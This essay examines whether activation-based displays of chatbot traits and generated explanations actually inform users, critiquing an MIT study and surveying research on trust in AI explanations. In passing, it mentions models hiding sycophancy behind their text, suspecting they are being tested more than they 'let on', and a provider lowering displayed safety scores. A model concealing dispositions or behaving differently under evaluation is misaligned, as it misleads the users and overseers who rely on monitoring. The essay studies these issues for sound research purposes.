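| Display and judges | User | Error against the display | Error against the judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display +0.5, judges +0.6 | Copies the display | 0 | 0.1 |
| | Agrees with the judges | 0.1 | 0 |
| Display −0.4, judges +0.6 | Copies the display | 0 | 1.0 |
| | Agrees with the judges | 1.0 | 0 |

When people are scored against the display, someone who copies it scores better both times, and the advantage is largest where the display is most wrong. An effect of −0.36 could therefore mean that people understood the chatbot better, that they deferred to the display, or both.

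Karny and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They argue that people couldn't simply read off the answer, because they had to judge the whole interaction and so combine readings from many turns. The results give this some support, because people with the updating display had no significant advantage over the static group on the last turn's scores, where copying the final sunburst should have helped them most.

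However, participants weren't clearly asked to judge the whole conversation. They were to "rate the activation level" of each trait now that they had observed the conversation, and according to the paper's methods section, the instructions didn't specify any particular part of it. "Activation level" also sounds more like a request for the display's numbers than for an opinion of the replies. The rating form appeared in the chat area, so the display was probably still visible beside it. A user could estimate a trait's average from the drift panel by finding the middle of its dots.

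More importantly, combining wrong readings gives a wrong answer. For example, empathy scores of −0.1, −0.3, −0.5, −0.6 and −0.5 over five turns average −0.4. Measured against that average, someone who copies the last score has an error of 0.1, and someone who averages all five has an error of 0. If the judges' rating is +0.6, both are about one unit away from it. The reply is a good answer to the charge that the task was mere copying, but it leaves open whether the scores describe the chatbot's behaviour.

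The results from people without a display give some reason for doubt, because these people may have done little better than chance at matching the chatbot's scores after talking with it for ten minutes. In the first session, their ratings after the chat had average errors of 0.64 for the assistant and 0.69 for the role-play character. If every score were 0.4 away from zero, random ratings would have an average error of about 0.70, and rating every trait 0 would give an error of only 0.40.

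Participants' average error, measured against the scores from the system prompt, also rose after the chat, from 0.57 to 0.63 for the assistant and from 0.63 to 0.71 for the role-play character. Karny and colleagues conclude that seeing a model's output doesn't help people understand its underlying behaviour. But the errors would also rise if the model's replies often didn't match the scores and people noticed.

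### The participant who thought the chatbot was kind

One participant, P224, asked the role-play character for advice on making friends and getting into audiobook narration. P224 saw the display updating but decided to judge the replies directly, called the chatbot "very kind and empathetic", and gave it the maximum empathy rating of +1. The empathy score was negative on every turn and averaged −0.38, so P224's error on this trait was 1.38, which helped put P224 in the 12th percentile for calibration.

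Karny and colleagues present this as a case where the display had the information needed to judge accurately and the user ignored it. Yet they also write that the replies read as supportive "on the surface". They think activations can reveal a disposition that the text does not show, and their main example is a model that gives in to a user's biases without showing it. This concern makes sense for sycophancy, because the user may end up with a worse answer. It is much less clear what hidden coldness behind kind and helpful replies would mean, or how it would harm someone who wanted advice about making friends.

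The score may also measure something other than empathy. One of the "unempathetic" prompts used to derive the empathy direction tells the chatbot to focus only on facts, so the score could fall whenever a conversation turns practical. In one of the other cases, the empathy score dropped to −0.65 when the user asked about a retirement account. In another, it averaged −0.46 over questions about politics and retirement savings.

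*White-Box Monitoring for Personality Mirroring in Conversational AI*, which also tracks traits through activations, found that topic explained 53–64% of the variation in trait profiles when users had no assigned personality. Chatbots may really behave differently when they discuss politics, so this doesn't show that such scores are wrong. The paper also compared activation shifts with features of the text and with an independent model judge's ratings, and both comparisons gave evidence that the output had changed too. The MIT follow-up has no such check on its participants' conversations.

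One of its cases does support the scores. P146 had the static display, which showed slight empathy (+0.08), but found the chatbot "incredibly robotic and uncaring" and rated its empathy −0.7. The scores for the later turns, which P146 never saw, averaged −0.51, so P146's rating, which relied on the replies, was closer to the hidden scores than to the visible one. The researchers chose four cases to illustrate how people used the displays and make no claim about how common each pattern is, so one case for the scores and one against are weak evidence either way.

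The appendices contain no independent ratings of the replies in the study. Karny and colleagues rebuilt the toxicity and sycophancy directions because the first versions validated poorly, and they recommend that future work check against human ratings. They also warn that a provider could lower the displayed sycophancy scores to make its product look safer. If an evaluation used those altered scores as its reference, users who believed them would count as well calibrated.

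Some of this could be settled without a new experiment. In the first session, all 246 people rated a chatbot without a display while the software logged its scores. Correlating the ratings with the scores for each trait would show whether they order the chatbots differently, on empathy for example, or differ only in how the scale is used. Blind raters could also score the existing transcripts.

### Studies of specialists, and a heatmap with known answers

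Studies of feature displays have mostly asked specialists whether a tool is usable. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* gave five PhD students half an hour to explore the features of a network that sorts news stories. They liked the tool but wanted to see whole articles, because they couldn't tell from a short snippet whether the network or the dataset's label was wrong. Copying a snippet into the tool's test box could also give different activations, because the original activations also depended on the omitted text. Some students doubted the quality of the features.

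*ConceptViz* (2025) tested a feature explorer with 12 computer science students who had all taken part in language model research. The study examined whether each part of the tool helped people understand features and whether the workflow was usable. It is encouraging that experts ask for more context and question the features, but neither sample provides much evidence of how the public would respond.

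The closest experiment to a coloured-text timeline used probabilities from the model's output instead of activations from its middle layers. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from an AI model, half of them wrong. One group saw the words shaded in red, with darker shades for words to which the model had assigned a lower probability. This group agreed with the AI more often than people with no uncertainty display, but no display reliably improved accuracy. The questions had known answers, so the researchers could measure accuracy as well as agreement, and measuring agreement alone would have made the shading look successful.

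### A test that separates accuracy from deference

A better test of the MIT display would have every participant read the same recorded conversations, either with or without a display. Several raters who never see the display's scores would judge the replies beforehand. The researchers would then choose conversations so that the display and the raters agree on half of them and clearly disagree on the rest, much as Villavicencio and colleagues balanced right and wrong answers. Recordings are less realistic than a live chat, but they ensure that each group judges the same behaviour.

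Raters could miss sycophancy that doesn't show in the text, so it needs a different reference. The researchers could ask the chatbot the same factual questions with and without a user's stated opinion and count how often the answer moves towards that opinion. A chatbot that moves 8 of 20 answers towards the user's opinion is more sycophantic than one that moves 1, however polite or blunt its replies sound.

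The study also needs a sham display, with scores from a different conversation. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) used a similar control for written explanations of a model's predictions. People classified the size of the model's error correctly 48% of the time with the real explanation, 46% with one from another case and 45% with none, and these differences were well within chance. Both kinds of explanation seemed to make people more confident, although the evidence for the sham ones was borderline (p = 0.051). Without the sham group, readers could have mistaken the extra confidence for evidence that the explanations were informative.

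For each group, the researchers could then fit

rating = a + b × raters' judgement + c × displayed score

where b measures how closely people follow what the raters saw in the replies, and c how closely they follow the display beyond that. In the example with a display at −0.4 and judges at +0.6, a pure copier has b = 0 and c = 1, while someone who relies entirely on the replies has b = 1 and c = 0. A person who gives both equal weight rates the chatbot 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = 0.1. In the sham group, the displayed scores carry no information about the conversation, so a value of c above zero is deference.

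The study would measure accuracy by how close participants' judgements came to the raters', and people shown the real display would have to be more accurate than both those shown the sham and those shown no display. The study would need about 120 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.36 standard deviations between two groups.

Participants should also make a decision that has a right answer, such as whether to let a vulnerable friend keep using the chatbot, and earn money if they get it right. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) paid people 25 cents for each correct judgement of an AI's answer and measured false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong. The equivalent for chatbots is the share of chatbots judged safe that are harmful.

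False trust can rise even as accuracy improves. Suppose 20 of 100 chatbots are harmful. Without a display, people judge 70 safe, including 10 harmful ones, so 70 of their 100 judgments are correct. With a display, they judge 85 safe, including 15 harmful ones, and 75 judgments are correct. Accuracy rises by five points, but false trust also rises, from 14% (10 of 70) to 18% (15 of 85).

A study could also test understanding, without relying on anyone's definition of empathy, by measuring how well people predict the chatbot's behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) scores interpretability tools by how much they help an AI agent predict a model's behaviour, compared with an agent that has no tool. In a version for people, participants would see two possible next replies, one from the chatbot and one from a chatbot with a different system prompt, and choose the one the chatbot wrote.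 Copying a score wouldn't be enough, because they would have to work out what it implies for the next reply.

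## How interface choices raise or lower trust

Research on other kinds of AI explanation is older and larger than research on displays of activations, and it covers many of the choices a timeline's designer has to make. In most of these experiments, people decide whether to accept an AI system's answer, but a timeline's reader also has to decide whether the display represents the system accurately. The experiments are therefore better evidence of which choices deserve attention than of how large their effects would be on a timeline.

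Researchers measure either reported trust, which is what people say on a questionnaire, or reliance, which is what they do, such as changing an answer to match the system's. Neither measure shows whether the trust is justified, because that also depends on whether the system is right. If a display leads people to accept 90% of a system's answers instead of 70%, that is an improvement when nearly all the extra answers are correct and over-trust when most of them are wrong.

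### What people report and what they do

*PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that matches each claim in a language model's answer about research papers with evidence for it. The 26 participants used both this interface and a baseline. They reported less trust in the language model when the evidence was in view (d = 0.44, p = 0.015), but their reliance on it didn't change significantly (p = 0.313). The sample was small enough to miss a moderate change. Alternatively, the paper suggests, people may have become more sceptical of the model but trusted the system as a whole because its design was so open.

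The experiment closest to coloured running text showed a mismatch in the other direction. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, analysed data from 286 people who labelled 15 tweets as offensive or not, then labelled them again with a classifier's labels on the screen. Some also saw four highlighted words in each tweet, either the words that had most influenced the classifier or words picked at random. The table shows the results for a classifier that was right 97% of the time.

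| Highlighted words | Reported trust (average score) | Own wrong labels changed to the classifier's right ones | Own right labels changed to the classifier's wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 26% | 6% |
| Most influential words | 2.7 | 32% | 36% |
| Random words | 2.7 | 19% | 17% |

People reported the most trust when they saw tweets without highlights, but they were six times as likely to give up a right answer for a wrong one when they saw the four influential words highlighted. The highlights were faithful to the classifier, which chose the same label from those four words alone as from the full tweet 98% of the time. Accurate highlights may have made a wrong label look well reasoned.

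This result is based on small numbers. Each group had about 32 people, and each person had at most one chance to follow this classifier into an error, so 36% and 6% represent at most about 11 and 2 people. Papenmeier and colleagues call their measure of reliance ambiguous and recommend further validation.

With a classifier that was right 76% of the time, highlighting random words lowered reported trust from 2.6 to 2.2, while highlighting the influential words left it unchanged. People who saw random highlights caught 19% of the classifier's errors that they had first agreed with, compared with 5% for people who saw no highlights. They also accepted 19% of its good corrections, compared with 33%. They seem to have become more sceptical of all the classifier's labels, without getting better at telling right labels from wrong ones.

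Losing justified trust is also harmful. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) report an image recognition experiment in which people underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to humans. A lens that gives a messy word list for a sound computation could have the same effect.

### More detail, fewer errors caught

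*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether showing people how a model works helps them catch its mistakes. Its four experiments involved 3,800 people, most of whom estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple model. The model multiplied each feature of an apartment by a fixed weight and added up the results. Everyone with the model saw essentially the same predictions, but only some people saw the weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom.

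People who saw a two-feature model with its weights shown were better at guessing what it would predict. In the first experiment, they also reported more confidence in the model than people who saw an eight-feature model without its weights. But they didn't follow its predictions any more closely, even though doing so would have made their own estimates more accurate.

The most surprising result involved an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model overpriced it because it added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see this weight corrected the error less than people who couldn't, and the result held when the researchers repeated the experiment with lower prices. The researchers suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd apartment. The screen showed the model's real weights, so even a perfectly faithful display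 can make people worse at noticing errors. A token-by-layer grid has thousands of cells, far more than the two to eight weights shown here.

Specialists have trouble with detailed displays too. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied data scientists who used two popular tools that chart how much each input contributes to a model's prediction. The researchers planted faults in US census data on incomes, such as changing the age of some high earners to 38. Only four of the 11 participants noticed a problem with the ages. One of the others saw that being 38 had an outsized effect on income, and wrote: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems but rated their understanding of the charts 5.6 out of 7.

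In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, at most 5.6% could accurately describe the score axis on any one chart. One tool labelled this axis just "Score". About half misunderstood it completely, and many thought it showed the model's predictions.

About half the people in the survey saw charts that swapped the names of the most and least important inputs. They were less confident that the model was reasonable, but no less confident that the charts were reasonable, and they rated the model just as ready for use. They seem to have blamed the model for a fault in the charts. Someone reading a timeline could likewise lose trust in a chatbot because a faulty explanation mentions deception.

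Experience helped a little, since people who had worked with machine learning longer read the charts more accurately and gave the model lower readiness ratings. But several of the people Kaur and colleagues observed trusted a tool because it was publicly available and popular. These tools explain predictions from tables of data, so the exact percentages may not apply to timelines. A column headed "empathy" is easier to understand than an axis headed "Score", so readers can more easily misread it without doubting themselves.

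### Empty reasons, longer answers and a confident tone

An explanation can raise trust while containing almost no information. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) asked 30 people to use a mock nutrition app to plan meals for a mother who dislikes salad. The app gave one group real explanations, a second group empty ones, and a third group none. One empty explanation told users to enter their weight because the algorithm takes it into account. People trusted the app about equally with real and empty explanations, and less with none. Four of the ten people in each of the first two groups chose the salad that the app recommended, while nobody in the third group did.

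With only ten people in each group, a gap of four against none would arise by chance about 9% of the time. One of the "empty" explanations also had some content, since it promised that the recommended meal would give the best result. The idea comes from a 1978 experiment in which the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues asked to go ahead of people at a photocopier. 60% of people agreed when given no reason, 93% when the reason was "because I have to make copies", and 94% when it was a real one. Those figures are for a small favour, and people paid more attention to the reason when the favour was bigger.

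*Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* found that people were more satisfied by longer explanations of psychological findings. But a longer generated explanation is less likely to be entirely true. If each claim independently had a 40% chance of being true, an explanation with five claims would be entirely true about 1% of the time.

Many chatbots now show their reasoning, or a summary of it, with their answers. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* compared several formats, each with about 25 high-school graduates. The participants judged an AI's answers to difficult science and mathematics problems, and half of those answers were wrong. In the table, the column for wrong answers can be calculated from the other two.

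| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

The paper concludes that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them. The results for the full reasoning look better than that. People who saw it accepted correct answers much more often, while acceptance of wrong answers hardly changed. False trust was highest (47.3%) among people who saw no explanation. However, each percentage for correct or wrong answers comes from about 100 judgements, so a difference of less than 14 points could easily be chance.

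Tone affects how closely people check. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one AI judgement on whether the behaviour in an illustrated scenario was morally acceptable, along with the AI's reasoning. The researchers had planted errors in much of this reasoning. Participants reported an error in 69% of cases with a contradiction, 66% with an invented detail and 39% with a missing step. They also reported errors in 16% of cases where the reasoning was sound.

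Confident phrases such as "without doubt" cut the odds that someone would report an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording. If half of readers would report an error with neutral wording, about 38% would with confident wording. Reported trust and agreement with the verdict hardly changed, so a questionnaire about trust would not have detected the effect. The estimate combines responses to sound and flawed reasoning, so the confident tone may have made people less suspicious in general rather than worse at spotting real errors.

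These results are a concern for generated explanations, which often state guesses as flatly as facts. The low rate for missing steps may be a bigger concern. A reader can look for an invented jacket in the text, but if a verbalizer leaves out something the model was representing, the omission isn't visible on the screen. Park and colleagues studied moral verdicts, where people already have opinions, and found that reported trust correlated strongly with agreement with the verdict (r = 0.82). Most readers have no opinion about what a model represents at a token, so they may have even less to check an explanation against.

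### Brain pictures and brain words

In three experiments, *Seeing is believing* (2008) found that people rated the reasoning in articles about the mind more highly when the text appeared with a brain image than with a bar graph or no image. This became a standard example of the persuasive power of scientific pictures, but it has not replicated well. *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image* (Michael, Newman and colleagues, 2013) repeated the experiment with the largest effect ten times, with 1,971 people. Combining these results with the original data gave an effect of 0.07 points on a four-point scale, compared with 0.26 in the original experiment.

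Across four experiments with 1,476 potential jurors, *Neuroimages as evidence in a mens rea defense* also found no evidence that brain images affected verdicts or sentences beyond the effect of expert testimony about the brain. In an experiment described by the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, brain scans made reports of research more interesting but didn't change how people judged the reasoning.

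There is stronger evidence that words about the brain are persuasive. *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (Weisberg, Keil and colleagues, 2008) found that adding irrelevant neuroscience to bad explanations of psychological findings made non-experts more satisfied with them. Michael and colleagues repeated this five times and found an effect of 0.40 points on a seven-point scale, with a 95% interval from 0.23 to 0.57. They suggest that the brain image may have had little effect because the article beside it already contained so much neuroscience.

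Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, collected ratings of explanations online from 430 people. Irrelevant neuroscience raised the ratings mostly among people with less expertise. In their classroom experiment, which had 887 students and used a single example, it lowered the average rating of a good explanation from 0.83 to 0.28 on a scale from −2 to 2, so the effect isn't universal. In *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, a plain reference to the brain raised ratings about as much as jargon did.

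If this carries over to AI, a caption that calls a display "a brain scan for AI", roughly as Pataranutaporn described the MIT sunburst, may raise trust more than the chart's scientific look does. That is a big assumption, because these experiments mostly measured how satisfying people found an explanation, not whether they relied on it.

A successful demonstration may be more persuasive than pictures or words. Ali, Lifshitz and Raz (2014), in *Empirical neuroenchantment*, built a fake brain scanner from medical scrap and an old salon hair dryer. They asked 58 students to think of two numbers, a colour and a country, then used a magician's trick to make the machine appear to read their minds. Overall, 76% of the students found the machine believable, as did about 65% of those whose professor had repeatedly taught them that such mind reading was impossible.

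Ali and colleagues can't separate the effect of the scanner from that of a university laboratory's authority. The students also had fairly good reason to believe in the machine, since they had just watched it get the right answers. But after this success, they became more willing to believe that it could read more complex thoughts. Visitors to a timeline could draw a similar conclusion from a few examples that work perfectly, like the spider prompt. Including a typical failure among the first examples would give them a more accurate idea of the tool.

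### Which remedies work

The interface change that most clearly helped was a specific warning. In their fourth experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues added a red message to the odd apartments saying that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. People who saw the message corrected the model's price more, and those who saw the model's weights no longer did significantly worse than those who didn't.

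This worked under ideal conditions, because the researchers knew which apartments were odd and showed the message only for those. A real timeline would need a detector, which would also raise false alarms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 explanations contain a serious error, and the detector catches 80% of these but also flags 10% of the rest. It would flag 40 bad explanations and 95 good ones, so only about 30% of the warnings would be right, and readers might learn to ignore them.

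The message also gave people something to check, unlike a standing notice that explanations may be wrong, such as the one in Neuronpedia's NLA demonstration. Timeline software could search the text for each quotation and, when one is missing, show a warning such as "This explanation quotes a title that does not appear in the text."

Asking people for their own judgement first has mixed support. In their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people price all twelve apartments before seeing the model. When they later revised their estimates, people who saw the model's weights corrected the odd prices about as well as those who didn't. But this procedure also meant that people saw the model later, so the experiment can't separate the effect of asking first from the effect of the delay. The researchers suggest hiding the details until a user asks for them, but they didn't test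 this.

Papenmeier and colleagues also had people label every tweet before seeing the classifier, and many of those shown highlights still gave up a correct answer. This may be because people in the apartment experiment saw a reminder of their first estimate, while people in the tweet experiment only knew that the second set of tweets was "very similar" to the first. A timeline should therefore keep the user's first judgement on the screen. Asking for a judgement at every token would be tiresome, but asking once before a user opens a flagged explanation would be practical.

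Conflicting evidence may encourage people to think more critically. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) observed people answering questions with ChatGPT, then ran an experiment on how explanations, sources and inconsistencies affected reliance. According to the summary in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources and inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong ones.

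The nearest equivalent in a timeline would be to show two or three samples that disagree, such as one that names the Joseon annals and one that mentions only a court record. But the inconsistencies in the experiment were in explanations for wrong answers. A verbalizer's true claims can also vary between samples, so this display could lower trust in true claims as well as false ones. In the table above, people accepted wrong answers least often when they saw arguments for and against an answer (47%, compared with 53% without any explanation), but this difference could easily be due to chance.

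Marks of uncertainty have had limited benefits. The red shading that Villavicencio and colleagues tested raised agreement with the AI without reliably improving accuracy. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* cites earlier work by Zhang and colleagues in which confidence scores helped people trust a system to the right degree but didn't improve their decisions. This makes sense because even a well-calibrated score of 70% on each of ten claims doesn't show which three are wrong.

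Giving readers easy access to the source text has the strongest argument in principle, because they can then check claims themselves. Results so far are mixed. Sources reduced reliance on wrong answers in one experiment, while the evidence shown in *PaperTrail* lowered reported trust but not reliance. A timeline always includes the text, so linking each checkable claim to the relevant passage would be easy. However, readers who see several claims confirmed may trust the unchecked ones too much.

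Remedies for over-trust can also make people distrust true and false claims alike. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* cites a study by Bo and colleagues in which several measures reduced over-reliance on language models but didn't improve appropriate reliance. Designers should therefore measure how often people reject true claims as well as how often they accept false ones.

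### "Thoughts into text"

Anthropic titled its public announcement of NLAs "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". It contrasts NLAs with older tools such as sparse autoencoders, whose output trained researchers have to interpret, and writes that the new method "does speak for itself". Anthropic undercuts this claim further down, where it warns that explanations can be wrong and writes that its own researchers try to confirm findings with independent methods before fully trusting them.

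The title also implies that the explanations are true, which the announcement leaves open. Anthropic says there that it can't check an explanation directly, because nobody knows what thoughts an activation encodes. Yet beside one example, it writes that an explanation "reveals" Claude's suspicion that it is being tested. That wording is justified only if the explanation is true. Elsewhere, Anthropic uses the more careful "suggest" for the same kind of evidence.

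Anthropic also writes that Claude suspects a test more often than it "lets on", a phrase that suggests concealment. But a model may fail to mention a test only because nothing in the task calls for it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues are more cautious in the technical paper about what their measure of evaluation awareness means.

Even if activations are thoughts in some useful sense, the text under the heading "Claude's thoughts" is another model's account of them, and the heading leaves that model out. The white jacket came from this second model. Still, there are reasonable arguments for the word "thoughts". It is short and immediately gives a newcomer an idea of what the tool is for. Some of what the explanations describe also affects what the model does, as in the experiments where researchers edited a planned rhyme or a reward for even numbers.

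### Headlines about consciousness

The Jacobian lens led to bolder claims in the press. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the AI model-sharing website Hugging Face, opens with the news as many readers would have seen it, that Anthropic can monitor Claude's internal thoughts and that headlines say the company has found consciousness. The article then goes through the research and concludes that it doesn't establish whether Claude has subjective experiences.

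Journalists could take the word "consciousness" from the scientific commentary. According to *J-Space*, Dehaene and Naccache go further than Anthropic in that commentary and regard the discovery as a landmark in consciousness research. They define consciousness by which information a system can select, use flexibly and monitor. They also list what Claude lacks, including a body with signals of pleasure and pain, brain systems for wakefulness and a lasting memory of events. A headline that uses the word has no room for their definition, and most readers will take "consciousness" to mean feelings and experience.

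"Mind reading" also suggests more reliable results than the lens gives. In one set of tests, Anthropic's researchers swapped one concept for another, such as France for China, and asked for facts such as the capital or the language. The swap produced the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials (40%), and in 101 (53%) when they doubled its strength. This is good evidence that the model often uses these representations, but someone who had read only about mind reading would expect a higher success rate.

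*J-Space* itself shows that plain wording can be interesting. Its author ran the spider example on a small 34-layer Gemma model and reports "spiders" at the top of the lens's list from layers 22 to 24, before words such as "legs" and "claws" replaced it. Readers can picture this easily, and the author observed every part of it.

### Captions that leave room for error

A plain caption names what is on the screen and where it came from. The counts in the table are invented.

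| Common wording | Plainer wording |
|---|---|
| "Claude's thoughts" | "A second model's description of Claude's activation" |
| "Claude suspects a test" | "2 of 5 explanations at this token mention a test" |
| "Claude is thinking about spiders" | "'Spiders' is first on the lens's list at this token" |
| "A brain scan for AI" | "Trait scores computed from the chatbot's activations" |

These captions are longer and duller, and some readers will skip them. Designers who want a metaphor could call a generated explanation a sketch. People expect a sketch to get the general shape right and some details wrong, which fits the finding that NLAs are better at themes than at names. They also know that someone other than the subject drew it. "Translation" would be worse, because it implies that the activation already contains sentences.

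The case for plainer wording rests mostly on the experiments with neuroscience terms, so it needs a direct test. Researchers could show two groups the same explanations, some true and some false, under the heading "Claude's thoughts" for one group and "A second model's description" for the other. If each person judged one false claim, the study would need nearly 400 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in acceptance from 50% to 40%. The true claims are needed because a heading that made people reject true and false claims equally would be no improvement.
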